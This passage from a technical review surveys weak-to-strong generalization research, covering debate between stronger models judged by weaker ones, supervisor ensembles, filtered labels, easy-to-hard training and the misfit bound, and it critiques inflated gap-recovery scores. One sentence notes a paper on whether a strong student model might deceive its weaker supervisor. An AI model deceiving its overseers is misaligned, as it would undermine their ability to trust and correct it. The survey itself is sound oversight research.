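Lang, Huang and Li, who also developed the selective-label method, ran such an experiment in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). They used Qwen-7B as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as both the debater and the student, and ruled out GPT-2 models as supervisors for the reason Radhakrishnan had given. They took at most 20,000 examples from each of four datasets and split each set of examples in half.

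1. *Hold a debate.* Two copies of Qwen-14B receive a question with a proposed answer. One has to argue that the answer is correct and the other that it is incorrect. The first copy makes its case, the second argues the opposite and attacks that case, and the first replies.
2. *Train the supervisors.* The researchers attach the transcript to the question and finetune Qwen-7B on the result, using correct labels. They train four supervisors this way, each on its own separately generated set of debates.
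3. *Label the other half.* All four supervisors predict the answers to the remaining questions, again with transcripts attached. The average of their predictions becomes the weak label.
4. *Train the student.* Qwen-14B trains on these labels.

The method draws on an old argument for debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater makes something up, the other has a reason to expose it. Training on correct labels should also help, because a supervisor can learn which kinds of argument to discount.

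The paper's sample debate is less reassuring than its argument. The question is what people use to lift scrap iron and other heavy magnetic loads, and the proposed answer, electromagnets, is right. The second debater claims that an electromagnet's field is too weak for such loads. The first replies that this is flawed and that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. Lang and colleagues present this reply as a convincing rebuttal, but the first debater only repeats its claim. A supervisor that didn't already know the answer would have little basis for choosing between the two.

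The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the student's PGR in brackets, rounded to a whole number. The weak supervisor and the strong ceiling are the reference models.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor, no debate | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Debate and four supervisors | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44) | 91.4 (41) | 92.6 (76) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51) | 88.2 (56) | 88.7 (69) | 89.9 |
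| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30) | 87.9 (17) | 88.8 (57) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35) | 49.5 (35) | 50.2 (70) | 50.8 |

The debate method produced the best student on all four datasets. The confidence loss beat naive finetuning only on BoolQ. That fits the earlier evidence that the loss needs a large gap between the models, since Qwen-14B is only twice the size of Qwen-7B, which is about four times the compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb.

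### How small gaps inflate PGR

Debate improved on naive finetuning by 18 to 35 percentage points of PGR, but by 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy. The figures differ so much because the supervisor was already close to the ceiling. On SciQ the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 3.4 points, so each additional point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR.

AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences about chatbot replies, is the extreme case. The researchers turned it into a yes/no task, where guessing should score about 50%. The supervisor scored 48.8%, and even the model trained on correct labels scored only 50.8%. A PGR of 70% here means the student gained 1.4 points and scored roughly at chance. In the example Izmailov gave from OpenAI's experiments, where the gap was 28 points, the same gain would have been a PGR of 5%.

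Dividing by a small gap also magnifies noise. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), which trained students under several supervisors, gives error margins for accuracy and PGR. For one student with a single supervisor and a gap of about 21 points, the margins were 0.9 points of accuracy and 4.2 points of PGR. Lang and colleagues give no error margins. If their accuracy margin were also 0.9 points, their PGR margin would be about 26 points on SciQ and 45 on AnthropicHH.

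The reference models' scores are also uncertain. If the AnthropicHH supervisor had scored one point higher, at 49.8%, the debate student's PGR would have fallen from 70% to 40% and the naive student's from 35% to −30%, with no change in either student. PGR is meaningless when a supervisor happens to beat the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case.

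The debate scores also use the wrong supervisor as the starting point. Lang and colleagues measured PGR from the accuracy of a single Qwen-7B model trained without debates. The student's actual supervisors were four models with access to transcripts, and the paper does not report their accuracy. They may have scored above 90.0% on SciQ, perhaps as high as the student. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure produced a slightly better student, but not how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from the student generalizing beyond them.

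### Which part of the method helped

Debate alone contributed very little. When Lang and colleagues trained a single supervisor on a single set of debates, its student was 0.2 points more accurate than the naive student on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, and no better on AnthropicHH.

Adding supervisors helped little unless they read different debates. In what the researchers call a finetune ensemble, four supervisors share the same transcripts and differ only in the random seed used in training. This added 0 to 0.2 points. In a debate ensemble, the version in the table, each supervisor has its own independently generated transcripts, and this added another 0.4 to 0.8 points. The researchers did not test four supervisors without transcripts, which would have shown how much averaging alone achieves.

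Going from three supervisors to four clearly improved the results, but five or six did about as well as four. Debates longer than three turns made the student worse, which Lang and colleagues attribute to Qwen-14B's difficulty following long transcripts.

They also compared debate with two other forms of scalable oversight. In consultancy, a single copy of the strong model argues for a randomly chosen answer. In market-making, it argues for the answer the ordinary supervisor rejected. Students trained with these methods did about as well as naive students. They did worse than the debate student on every dataset, by 0.9 to 1.1 points on SciQ and BoolQ and by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the other two.

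This comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. The researchers acknowledge that consultancy is a weak opponent, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Debate also ran for three turns, while consultancy and market-making ran for one, and the paper does not make clear whether those two methods used four supervisors with separate transcripts. If they used only one, the fair comparison is with the single-supervisor version of debate, which scored 91.7% on SciQ, against 91.5% for consultancy and 91.6% for market-making.

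The method also takes a lot of compute. Qwen-14B has to write twelve arguments, over four three-turn debates, about every example in both the supervisors' training data and the student's.

### Combining supervisors without debate

Other researchers had already tried to improve supervisors by combining several of them. The simplest way is bagging, in which each model trains on a different random sample of the data and the models vote or average their predictions. Boosting trains the models one after another, and each round of training puts more emphasis on the examples that earlier models got wrong.

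In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on SciQ with GPT-2 models. Bagging 17 copies of the smallest model raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. Larger students benefited less. GPT-2-medium improved by 1.9 points and GPT-2-large by 1.2, while GPT-2-XL stayed at 68.2%, below the ensemble supervising it.

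More accurate labels did not always produce a better student. Sang and colleagues also built an ensemble from different internal layers of one GPT-2-medium model. It was more accurate than a bagged ensemble of seven GPT-2-medium models (71.9% against 71.4%), yet both students learned less from it. The layers of a single model may make similar mistakes, which a student can learn more easily than scattered ones. This would agree with OpenAI's finding that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Boosting with standard AdaBoost left the supervisor almost unchanged and made all three students slightly worse. By the third round, the newly trained supervisor was close to guessing. One likely reason is that boosting focuses later models on unusually hard examples, which teach them little about the task as a whole.

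Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, got better results from boosting by applying it to individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. After each round, their method puts more weight on the correct-answer tokens that the latest supervisor failed to predict, and the next supervisor trains mainly on those. To label a new question, up to five supervisors write the answer together, choosing each token by combining their probabilities, with more weight on the more accurate supervisors. A new supervisor joins only if its weighted error rate is lower than the original pretrained model's.

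With Qwen2.5-3B supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student, the method improved both supervisor and student accuracy on three question-answering datasets. On Quartz, which tests reasoning about cause and effect, a single supervisor scored 81.3% and its student 85.0%. The ensemble scored 85.2% and its student 88.1%, just below the ceiling of 88.8%. Unlike Lang and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues report the improved supervisor's accuracy, so readers can separate the gain from better supervision from the student's generalization beyond it. Measured from the single supervisor, PGR rose from 49% to 91%. Measured from the ensemble that supplied the labels, it was 81%. On the ARC science questions, the ensemble's student had a PGR of 87% measured from the single supervisor and 71% measured from the ensemble. On the mathematics dataset, the figures were 79% and 53%. The student did generalize beyond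 the ensemble, but measuring from the single supervisor makes PGR roughly 10 to 25 points higher.

Even the lower figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the students in these tests also trained on the half of the data that had correct labels, which OpenAI had withheld from its students. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues left that half out and found consistent improvements, except where the models were too small to learn the task. They found the same with ordinary AdaBoost on SciQ, using OpenAI's published code. Sang and colleagues' failure on the same dataset may therefore have been due more to their small models than to boosting itself.

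Bagging and boosting combine generalists, each of which attempts every question. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) instead used specialists, modeled on a team of human experts. It divided ImageNet's 1,000 image categories among two, then four, then eight supervisors, so each supervisor in the last stage covered only 125. The supervisors were all built on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was DINOv2, a much stronger vision model.

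Choosing the right specialist for an image is difficult because the choice depends on the unknown answer. Liu and Alahi use the student's own predictions to choose. The student first trains on a generalist's labels. Then, for each image, the method selects the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction and trains the student on that specialist's label. A student that recognizes a bird but not its species can therefore learn from the bird specialist. The method discards labels when the specialist and the student disagree too much, and it repeats the process with narrower specialists.

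The student's choices achieved about two-thirds of the accuracy gain that perfect assignment would have given. With eight specialists and the filtering step, the method beat a single supervisor by more than 15% in PGR. Like the confidence loss, however, it relies on the student being roughly right from the start. If the student confidently puts an image in the wrong category, the method will tend to select a specialist that can only agree or make a similar mistake.

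### When debate helps a weak judge

Sang and colleagues also tried debate, a year before Lang and colleagues, and it made the labels worse. Their supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-chat and the debaters were copies of Qwen-7B. The supervisor labeled 67.6% of SciQ examples correctly without debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. The student's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one case the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject matter of organic chemistry when asked directly, but accepted it when given arguments on both sides.

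When Qwen-7B supplied background knowledge about each question instead of arguing, label accuracy rose to 74.9% and the student's accuracy to 84.8%. So the larger model had useful information, but the small one could not extract it from a debate. The supervisors in Lang and colleagues' experiment were about four times larger than this small model and had trained on transcripts with the correct answers, whereas this one had only a prompt.

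A larger Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the problem was not specific to one small model. In it, copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks in front of weaker judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on what the judge could see.

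On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. This is unsurprising, because the debaters could quote passages the judge lacked. Judges did better still when they read the text themselves. On text questions where nobody had hidden information, debate modestly improved GPT-3.5's results, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and worsened Gemma 7B's. These questions more closely resemble weak-to-strong generalization, where the supervisor lacks ability rather than access to a document.

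These models are now old, and results with newer ones are more favorable but still mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposes an answer, and a second copy, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. The weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends an answer it generated itself, so the proposer is not forced to argue for something it considers false.

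Debate improved the judge in three of the five pairs:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

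Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Of the five changes, only the first three are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the improvement for the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one programming task, the proposer's code accepted some inputs that had no solution. On its own, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the task and approved the code. The critic then pointed out a lower bound that the code had missed and gave a small input that would make the code fail. The judge worked through that input and changed its verdict.

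Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. Their critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% when a critic took part. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the warning by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

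The companion post *When does debate help a weak judge?* summarizes this as a capability threshold that the judge must pass. The programming results fit, since the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems alone and the two that did not could solve 59% and 52%. But the paper itself found that a judge's raw ability did not predict the outcome across all five pairs. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles and still benefited greatly. Being able to check a specific objection seems to matter more for a judge than being able to solve the problem, though with only five pairs this is just a plausible hypothesis.

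It does cast further doubt on the 70% PGR that Lang and colleagues reported for AnthropicHH. A Qwen-14B model trained on correct labels barely beat guessing on that task, so untrained copies of it are unlikely to have given the supervisors much useful information. The gain is more likely to be noise. On SciQ, where the larger model had a real advantage, debate may well have helped.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first message accounted for the entire benefit and later rebuttals changed almost nothing, which matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that three rounds were no better than one. A single criticism per example would take much less computation than Lang and colleagues' twelve arguments. But Elasky and colleagues measured only the judges' labels and trained no model on them, so their result doesn't show whether the criticism would improve a student. That should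 be tested rather than assumed, because Sang and colleagues had students that learned less from a more accurate supervisor.

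## The setup applied to vision, reasoning, preferences and safety properties

A student that rejects its supervisor's label on a yes/no question has only one other answer to give, but most tasks allow more. A supervisor may have to choose among a thousand image categories, write a solution to a mathematics problem, or reply to a user. Burns and colleagues had already tested chess moves in their main experiments and ImageNet in an appendix. Researchers who went further had to decide again what counts as a weak label and which model serves as the ceiling, and those choices explain some of the highest later scores.

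### Images

Image classification experiments stay closest to the original design. The supervisor gives a probability for every category, the student learns to match those probabilities, and the ceiling is the same kind of student trained on correct labels. In the ImageNet test by Guo and colleagues, who proposed the adaptive confidence loss, the supervisor scored 80.4% and the ceiling 83.5%. The student, a vision transformer, reached 82.3% with ordinary distillation (a PGR of 62%) and 82.5% with the adaptive loss (68%). On iNaturalist, which has photographs of about 8,000 species, the PGRs were about 53% with ordinary distillation and 58% with the adaptive loss.

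The paper's abstract also says the approach beats finetuning the strong model on the whole dataset, but this holds only for students that also trained on correct labels. No student trained only on the supervisor's predictions reached its ceiling on ImageNet, iNaturalist or CIFAR-100.

The CIFAR-100 results are harder to explain than the ImageNet ones. The ImageNet student had pretrained on the same images without labels, so weak labels could plausibly elicit what it had learned. But the CIFAR-100 ceilings were models trained from scratch, and ordinary distillation still recovered between 48 and 84% of the gap. If the weakly supervised students also started from scratch, as is normal in distillation research, they had no pretrained knowledge to elicit. The weak labels may also have been more accurate than the teacher's test accuracy suggests, because in ordinary distillation a teacher labels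 the same images it trained on. OpenAI had split its data to avoid this.

### Worked solutions

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) applied the experiment to mathematics, using GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The supervisor wrote full solutions, with reasoning and a final answer, and the student learned to write its own. Three small models, including Gemma-2b, served as supervisors, and Llama2-70b was the student. The ceiling was Llama2-70b finetuned on correct solutions.

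Naive finetuning barely worked. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with the supervisor's 25.2%, and on MATH it scored 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%. A wrong solution is probably a more harmful label than a wrong yes-or-no answer, because the student also learns to reproduce the faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model leaves out the doubling and answers 15 instead of 25.

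OpenAI's confidence loss does not carry over easily, because it needs a fixed set of possible answers. Yang and colleagues instead use the student's own attempts to decide which solutions to trust:

1. *Keep the answers that agree.* The researchers put four of the supervisor's solutions, unchecked, into the student's prompt and have it solve the training questions. They keep only the questions on which student and supervisor reach the same final answer, and finetune the student on those solutions.
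2. *Learn from the disagreements.* The finetuned student solves each question several times. If one answer comes up often enough, the researchers treat it as correct. They then train the student to prefer solutions that reach this answer over solutions that don't, with the supervisor's solution as one of each pair.

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the best student scored 60.1% on GSM8K after step 1 and 64.5% after step 2. The final score on MATH was 16.0%. On the hardest MATH problems, students trained this way scored above the ceiling.

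Most of the GSM8K improvement required no training. Llama2-70b scored 56.5% with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, almost twice what it scored after naive finetuning on the full set. With better-chosen examples, prompting alone reached 64.1%. Naive finetuning had therefore suppressed an ability the student already had, and much of the two-step method's gain came from avoiding that damage. PGR does not show this kind of damage, as was also the case in OpenAI's chess experiments.

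The problem was more pronounced with a newer student, Llama3-70b. In preliminary tests, prompting already brought out most of what it could do on GSM8K and MATH, and finetuning added little or lowered performance. The researchers therefore turned to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as supervisor. On the 313 test questions, the supervisor scored 11.8%, the naively finetuned student 12.5% and the student trained with the full method 15.7%, a difference of ten questions between the two students. The training questions came without solutions, so the researchers could not measure a ceiling or compute PGR.

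### Filtered labels and the loss of hard questions

Agreement between answers is a useful sign that a label is correct. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* used it to judge how much to trust a supervisor. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later found, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, that filtering labels by agreement has a drawback.

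Their supervisor solves each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the weak label, and the share of attempts that reached it serves as the supervisor's confidence. Discarding low-confidence labels makes the remaining ones more accurate, but the discarded questions are mostly the hard ones. On MATH's difficulty scale of 1 to 5, the average for the training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the filter tightened, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. When the researchers kept only questions on which all ten answers agreed, Llama 3 70B scored 22.6% on MATH, below its supervisor's 23.8%, which is a PGR of −13%.

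The remedy is to bring the hard questions back with better labels. A student first trains on the filtered set, which usually makes it better than its supervisor. It then answers the discarded questions, and the researchers keep the answers it gives consistently. They train a fresh copy of the strong model on the filtered set plus the questions with these new answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGR in brackets, for the best filter settings.

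| Student and dataset | Weak supervisor | Naive finetuning | Filtered labels | Filtered labels plus relabeled questions | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 (7) | 80.3 (99) | 81.5 (121) | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 (36) | 34.4 (113) | 35.2 (121) | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 (51) | 71.1 (83) | 72.9 (90) | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 (66) | 21.2 (120) | 21.8 (127) | 19.6 |

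Filtering accounts for most of the improvement, and relabeling adds between 0.6 and 1.8 points. On SciQ, a classification task, the full method raised Qwen-14B's PGR only from 50% to 61%.

In three of the four rows the student beats its ceiling, which Izmailov had said nobody should expect. The choice of settings explains part of this. Shi and colleagues tried 15 combinations of filters for Llama 3 on MATH, and PGR ranged from 34% to 121%. They chose the best one by its test score, which again requires the correct answers. The 70% threshold that suited Llama 3 on MATH gave DeepSeek a PGR of only 61%, lower than naive finetuning, which uses no filter. The main MATH test also had only 500 questions, and DeepSeek's best result fell from 127% to 107% on a test set ten times larger.

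The ceiling may also be too low. The ceiling model is trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset, and those in MATH often skip steps, which makes them hard for language models to imitate. The supervisors here were finished chat models, which Shi and colleagues chose partly because they write more natural answers. A small chat model's full working could easily be better training material than a terse official solution. In that case, a PGR above 100% would reflect how poorly the reference solutions work as training material, and we could infer little from it about how much of the strong model's ability the weak labels recovered.

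### Preferences without an answer key

OpenAI's preference task required the student to judge which of two replies a person would prefer. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) had the student write replies instead. The supervisors were three models of seven or eight billion parameters, finetuned on replies that people had preferred. They wrote replies to new prompts, and the student, Llama2-70b, learned to imitate those replies.

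In each of three further rounds, the researchers trained the student toward the supervisor reply to which it assigned the highest probability and away from replies by a copy of the student that they had trained to behave badly. They also trained the supervisors, using the student's replies as good examples.

Replies can't be marked simply right or wrong, so the researchers scored the models with a separate reward model and with comparisons by GPT-4 and people. The average reward across three datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness was 49.4 for naive finetuning, 49.1 for OpenAI's confidence loss and 67.9 for the new method. Human raters preferred replies from the student trained with the new method to those from the confidence-loss student in 69 to 91% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

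This is a large improvement, but the method had information that the two baselines lacked. The badly behaved student learned from badly behaved supervisors, which had been trained on real examples of bad replies. The supervisors also improved during training. By the end they outscored the best students trained with rival methods, and when Lyu and colleagues froze them, the student did worse. The main results include no strong ceiling, so it is unclear from them how much of Llama2-70b's ability the training recovered.

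### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student can surpass its supervisor in properties other than accuracy. In the main experiments, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. The researchers tested four properties:

- *Fairness:* how much the model's predictions of who earns over $50,000 differ between men and women.
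- *Out-of-distribution robustness:* accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- *Adversarial robustness:* accuracy on inputs altered to mislead the model.
- *Privacy:* how little of its training emails the model reproduces when given their opening words.

The supervisor provides ordinary task labels, or generated text in the privacy experiments. The training loss can include a term that rewards the property being studied, and the researchers used this term for neither model, for the supervisor only, or for both. The ceiling is a strong model trained on correct labels, with the added term set to give the best balance between accuracy and the property. The table shows where the student surpassed its supervisor and the ceiling surpassed the student.

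| Which model trained for the property | Fairness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is the weakest evidence of transfer, even though its results look best, because a student that trains directly for fairness may become fairer whatever its supervisor is like. The middle row is a better test. In that row, the student became fairer than it was without any fairness training, so it inherited some fairness from its supervisor, but it did not become fairer than its supervisor. The student surpassed its supervisor only on out-of-distribution robustness (75% against 72%), and it had also done so when neither model trained for robustness.

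Privacy was unlikely to carry over from supervisor to student, because privacy training limits what a model memorizes from its own training data, and the student trains on a different set of emails. Larger models also memorize more, and even the ceiling was less private than the supervisor. When only the supervisor had privacy training, it reproduced 14% of the text and the student reproduced 44%. When both had it, the student reproduced 26%. PGR makes no sense for a property that gets worse with size, because the larger model is then the weaker one.

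Pawelczyk and colleagues treated safety as a set of measurable properties. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines a separate question, whether a strong student might deceive its supervisor.

### Correct labels on easy questions only

Filtering makes the experiment more like a related design called easy-to-hard generalization, which Burns and colleagues had also tried in an appendix. Suppose a supervisor can answer 70 of 100 questions. In a weak-to-strong experiment, it labels all 100, and the student may copy the errors in the 30 or so wrong labels. In an easy-to-hard experiment, it labels only the 70 it can answer, so the student has no errors to copy, but what it learns may not extend to the other 30, which are harder than any it has seen.

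Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often does extend. They gave Llama-2-70b correctly answered easy questions, either as examples in the prompt or as finetuning data, and tested it on hard ones. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their ceiling is the same model given hard questions with correct answers. The score resembles PGR but has a different starting point:

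Supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, and "unsupervised" means the strong model given no examples. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because an unsupervised strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments.

Easy data usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap, but less when the difference in difficulty was large. On college-level science and mathematics questions, prompting with eighth-grade science questions recovered 74%, and prompting with third-grade questions recovered 57%. Easy data can be the better choice if hard questions are difficult to label. In one test, easy data with 10% wrong labels was more useful than hard data with 20% wrong labels. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

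In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained both problem solvers and reward models on easy problems. The reward models were trained to assess solutions to MATH problems of levels 1 to 3, then used to score attempts at levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues hoped that the ability to assess solutions would extend to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with such a reward model solved 34.0% of a test set covering all five levels, while the same base model finetuned on solutions from all levels solved at most 31.4%. They chose not to report a measure like PGR because models with only easy supervision sometimes beat the models meant to be their ceiling.

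Easy-to-hard generalization requires human supervisors to know which questions they can answer reliably, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant for cases where they do not know, or where every question that matters is too hard for them.

### Critiques in the prompt

Some papers from 2026 use the name for methods that work without training the strong model. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) describe their method, *CritICL*, as inference-time weak-to-strong generalization, meaning that the weak models influence the strong one only while it answers. They cite another such method, W2S-AlignTree, which uses tree search.

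In CritICL, three small Qwen models answer about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH five times each. The researchers use the correct answers to identify the failures. GPT-4o-mini then classifies each mistake and writes a critique of it. A larger Qwen model's prompt for each new question includes up to five of these critiques, chosen to match the mistakes that models of its family tend to make.

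Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2% across five mathematics benchmarks with the critiques and 45.8% with no examples. Most of that difference comes from having examples at all, since five correct worked solutions brought the model to 56.3%. The choice of critiques also matters. In a comparison apparently run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, since the CritICL scores are the same, well-matched critiques gave 59.2% on MATH and randomly chosen ones gave 53.1%, slightly less than randomly chosen correct solutions (54.6%).

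The matching works because small and large models from one family make similar kinds of mistakes. The frequency of each kind of mistake in the small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with its frequency in Qwen2.5-72B, but only 0.46 when the small models came from the Llama family. Human supervisors don't belong to a model family, so they may not be able to provide this kind of guidance.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not finetune the strong model on weak labels, but CritICL departs further from OpenAI's experiment in its source of supervision. It checks every small model's answer against the correct one and has another model explain what went wrong, so the small models supply mistakes rather than supervision. Yang and colleagues also tried prompting without training, but Llama2-70b had to use four solutions that nobody had checked.

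The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" originally referred to an experiment in which a strong model had to learn from a weaker supervisor's unchecked answers. This still describes the image students trained on weak labels alone and the students in both mathematics papers. MACPO starts with this setup but moves away from it as its supervisors improve. Easy-to-hard generalization is a different experiment with its own name. CritICL is also a different experiment, though it still uses the original name.

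## Theorems on when a student can beat its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly could never beat it, so any gain has to come from labels the student fails to match. A theory has to explain why these mismatches remain, since training is meant to remove them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by whether they rely on a student with more capacity than its teacher, heavier regularization, or early stopping. Two theorems from 2024 depend less on the details of training. One relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with the teacher after training, and the other to whether the examples the teacher gets wrong are close to ones it gets right.

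### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. A model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. The misfit is the same quantity measured between the student's answers and the teacher's. Their theorem is

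student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

So the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to imitate it. The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, but it has three conditions:

- *Best fit:* the student has the smallest misfit of all the functions it could have learned, as if it had trained on unlimited weak labels.
- *Convexity:* blending the answers of any two possible students, in any proportion, gives another possible student. This holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer.
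- *Realizability:* one of the possible students answers everything correctly.

A test with two questions illustrates this. Each model's pair of answers is a point on a plane. Both correct answers are 0, so the truth is at (0,0), and the teacher answers 3 and 4. Suppose the student can give any answer to the first question but only 0 to the second. The possible students then form the horizontal axis, and the one closest to the teacher is (3,0). Using totals instead of averages, the teacher's error is 3² + 4² = 25, the misfit is 4² = 16, and the student's error is 3² = 9. The student repeats the teacher's mistake on the first question but not on the second, where it can only answer 0.

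The general proof uses the same picture. Let g be the truth, t the teacher and s the student. The student is the projection of t onto the set of possible students, meaning the point in that set closest to t.

1. *Move from the student toward the truth.* The set is convex and contains g, so s + λ(g − s) is also a possible student for any λ between 0 and 1.
2. *Compare distances to the teacher.* The new point cannot be closer to t than s is. Writing out the squared distances gives 2(g − s)·(t − s) ≤ λ|g − s|².
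3. *Shrink the step.* As λ approaches 0, so does the right-hand side, which means that (g − s)·(t − s) ≤ 0. Seen from the student, the truth and the teacher are at least 90 degrees apart.
4. *Apply Pythagoras.* With an angle of 90 degrees or more, |t − g|² ≥ |t − s|² + |s − g|². Rearranging this gives the bound.

When the angle is wider than 90 degrees, the gain exceeds the misfit. If the possible students were limited to the points from −1 to 1 on the axis, the one closest to the teacher would be (1,0). The misfit would be 20, so the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 5, and the actual error would be 1.

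Without convexity, the theorem can fail. Suppose the only possible students are (0,0) and (6,1). Their squared distances from the teacher are 25 and 18, so training picks (6,1). Its error is 37, worse than the teacher's 25, even though (0,0) has zero error.

### How well the bound matched experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks, with a two-layer network teaching an eight-layer one and only the last layer trainable. Over 100 tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The two stayed close when they added a nonlinear function after the last layer, which breaks convexity. They then had very small models teach a larger one to predict properties of molecules, and the plotted gains again rose with the misfit. Results on essay scores and French reviews looked similar.

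The molecular error figures fit the theorem less well than the plots suggest. Under the theorem, a student's error should be at most its teacher's error minus the misfit. Each of the three datasets had eight teachers, and the table shows the student with the lowest such limit for each dataset.

| Dataset | Teacher's error minus misfit | That student's actual error | Lowest actual error among the eight students |
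|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

In all 24 cases, the student's average error was above the supposed limit. Five of the limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. This is probably because the real tasks break the theorem's conditions. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues addresses this situation by adding terms for limited data and a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the best possible student.

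The two-question test shows why that term matters. If the truth moves from (0,0) to (0,a), no student on the axis can reach it. The student is still (3,0) and the misfit is still 16, but the gain is now 16 − 8a. At a = 0.5, the best possible student has an error of only 0.25, yet the gain falls from 16 to 12. At a = 2, the gain is zero. At a = 4, the teacher is right about the second question, but the student can't copy that answer, so its error is 16 higher than the teacher's.

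Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal deliberately by having the eight-layer network teach the two-layer one. The misfit then matched how much worse the student did than its teacher, rather than how much better. The same thing happened when the two-layer network taught the eight-layer one and both had little pretraining data, because the larger network had then learned worse features. A large misfit can therefore accompany a large gain over the teacher or an equally large loss.

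The researchers also suggest using the bound to choose among students trained by different teachers. This method picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL, and the fourth best of eight on FreeSolv. However, it requires the teacher's true error, and anyone who can measure that has correct answers they could use to test the students directly.

### Classification, and averages over many teachers

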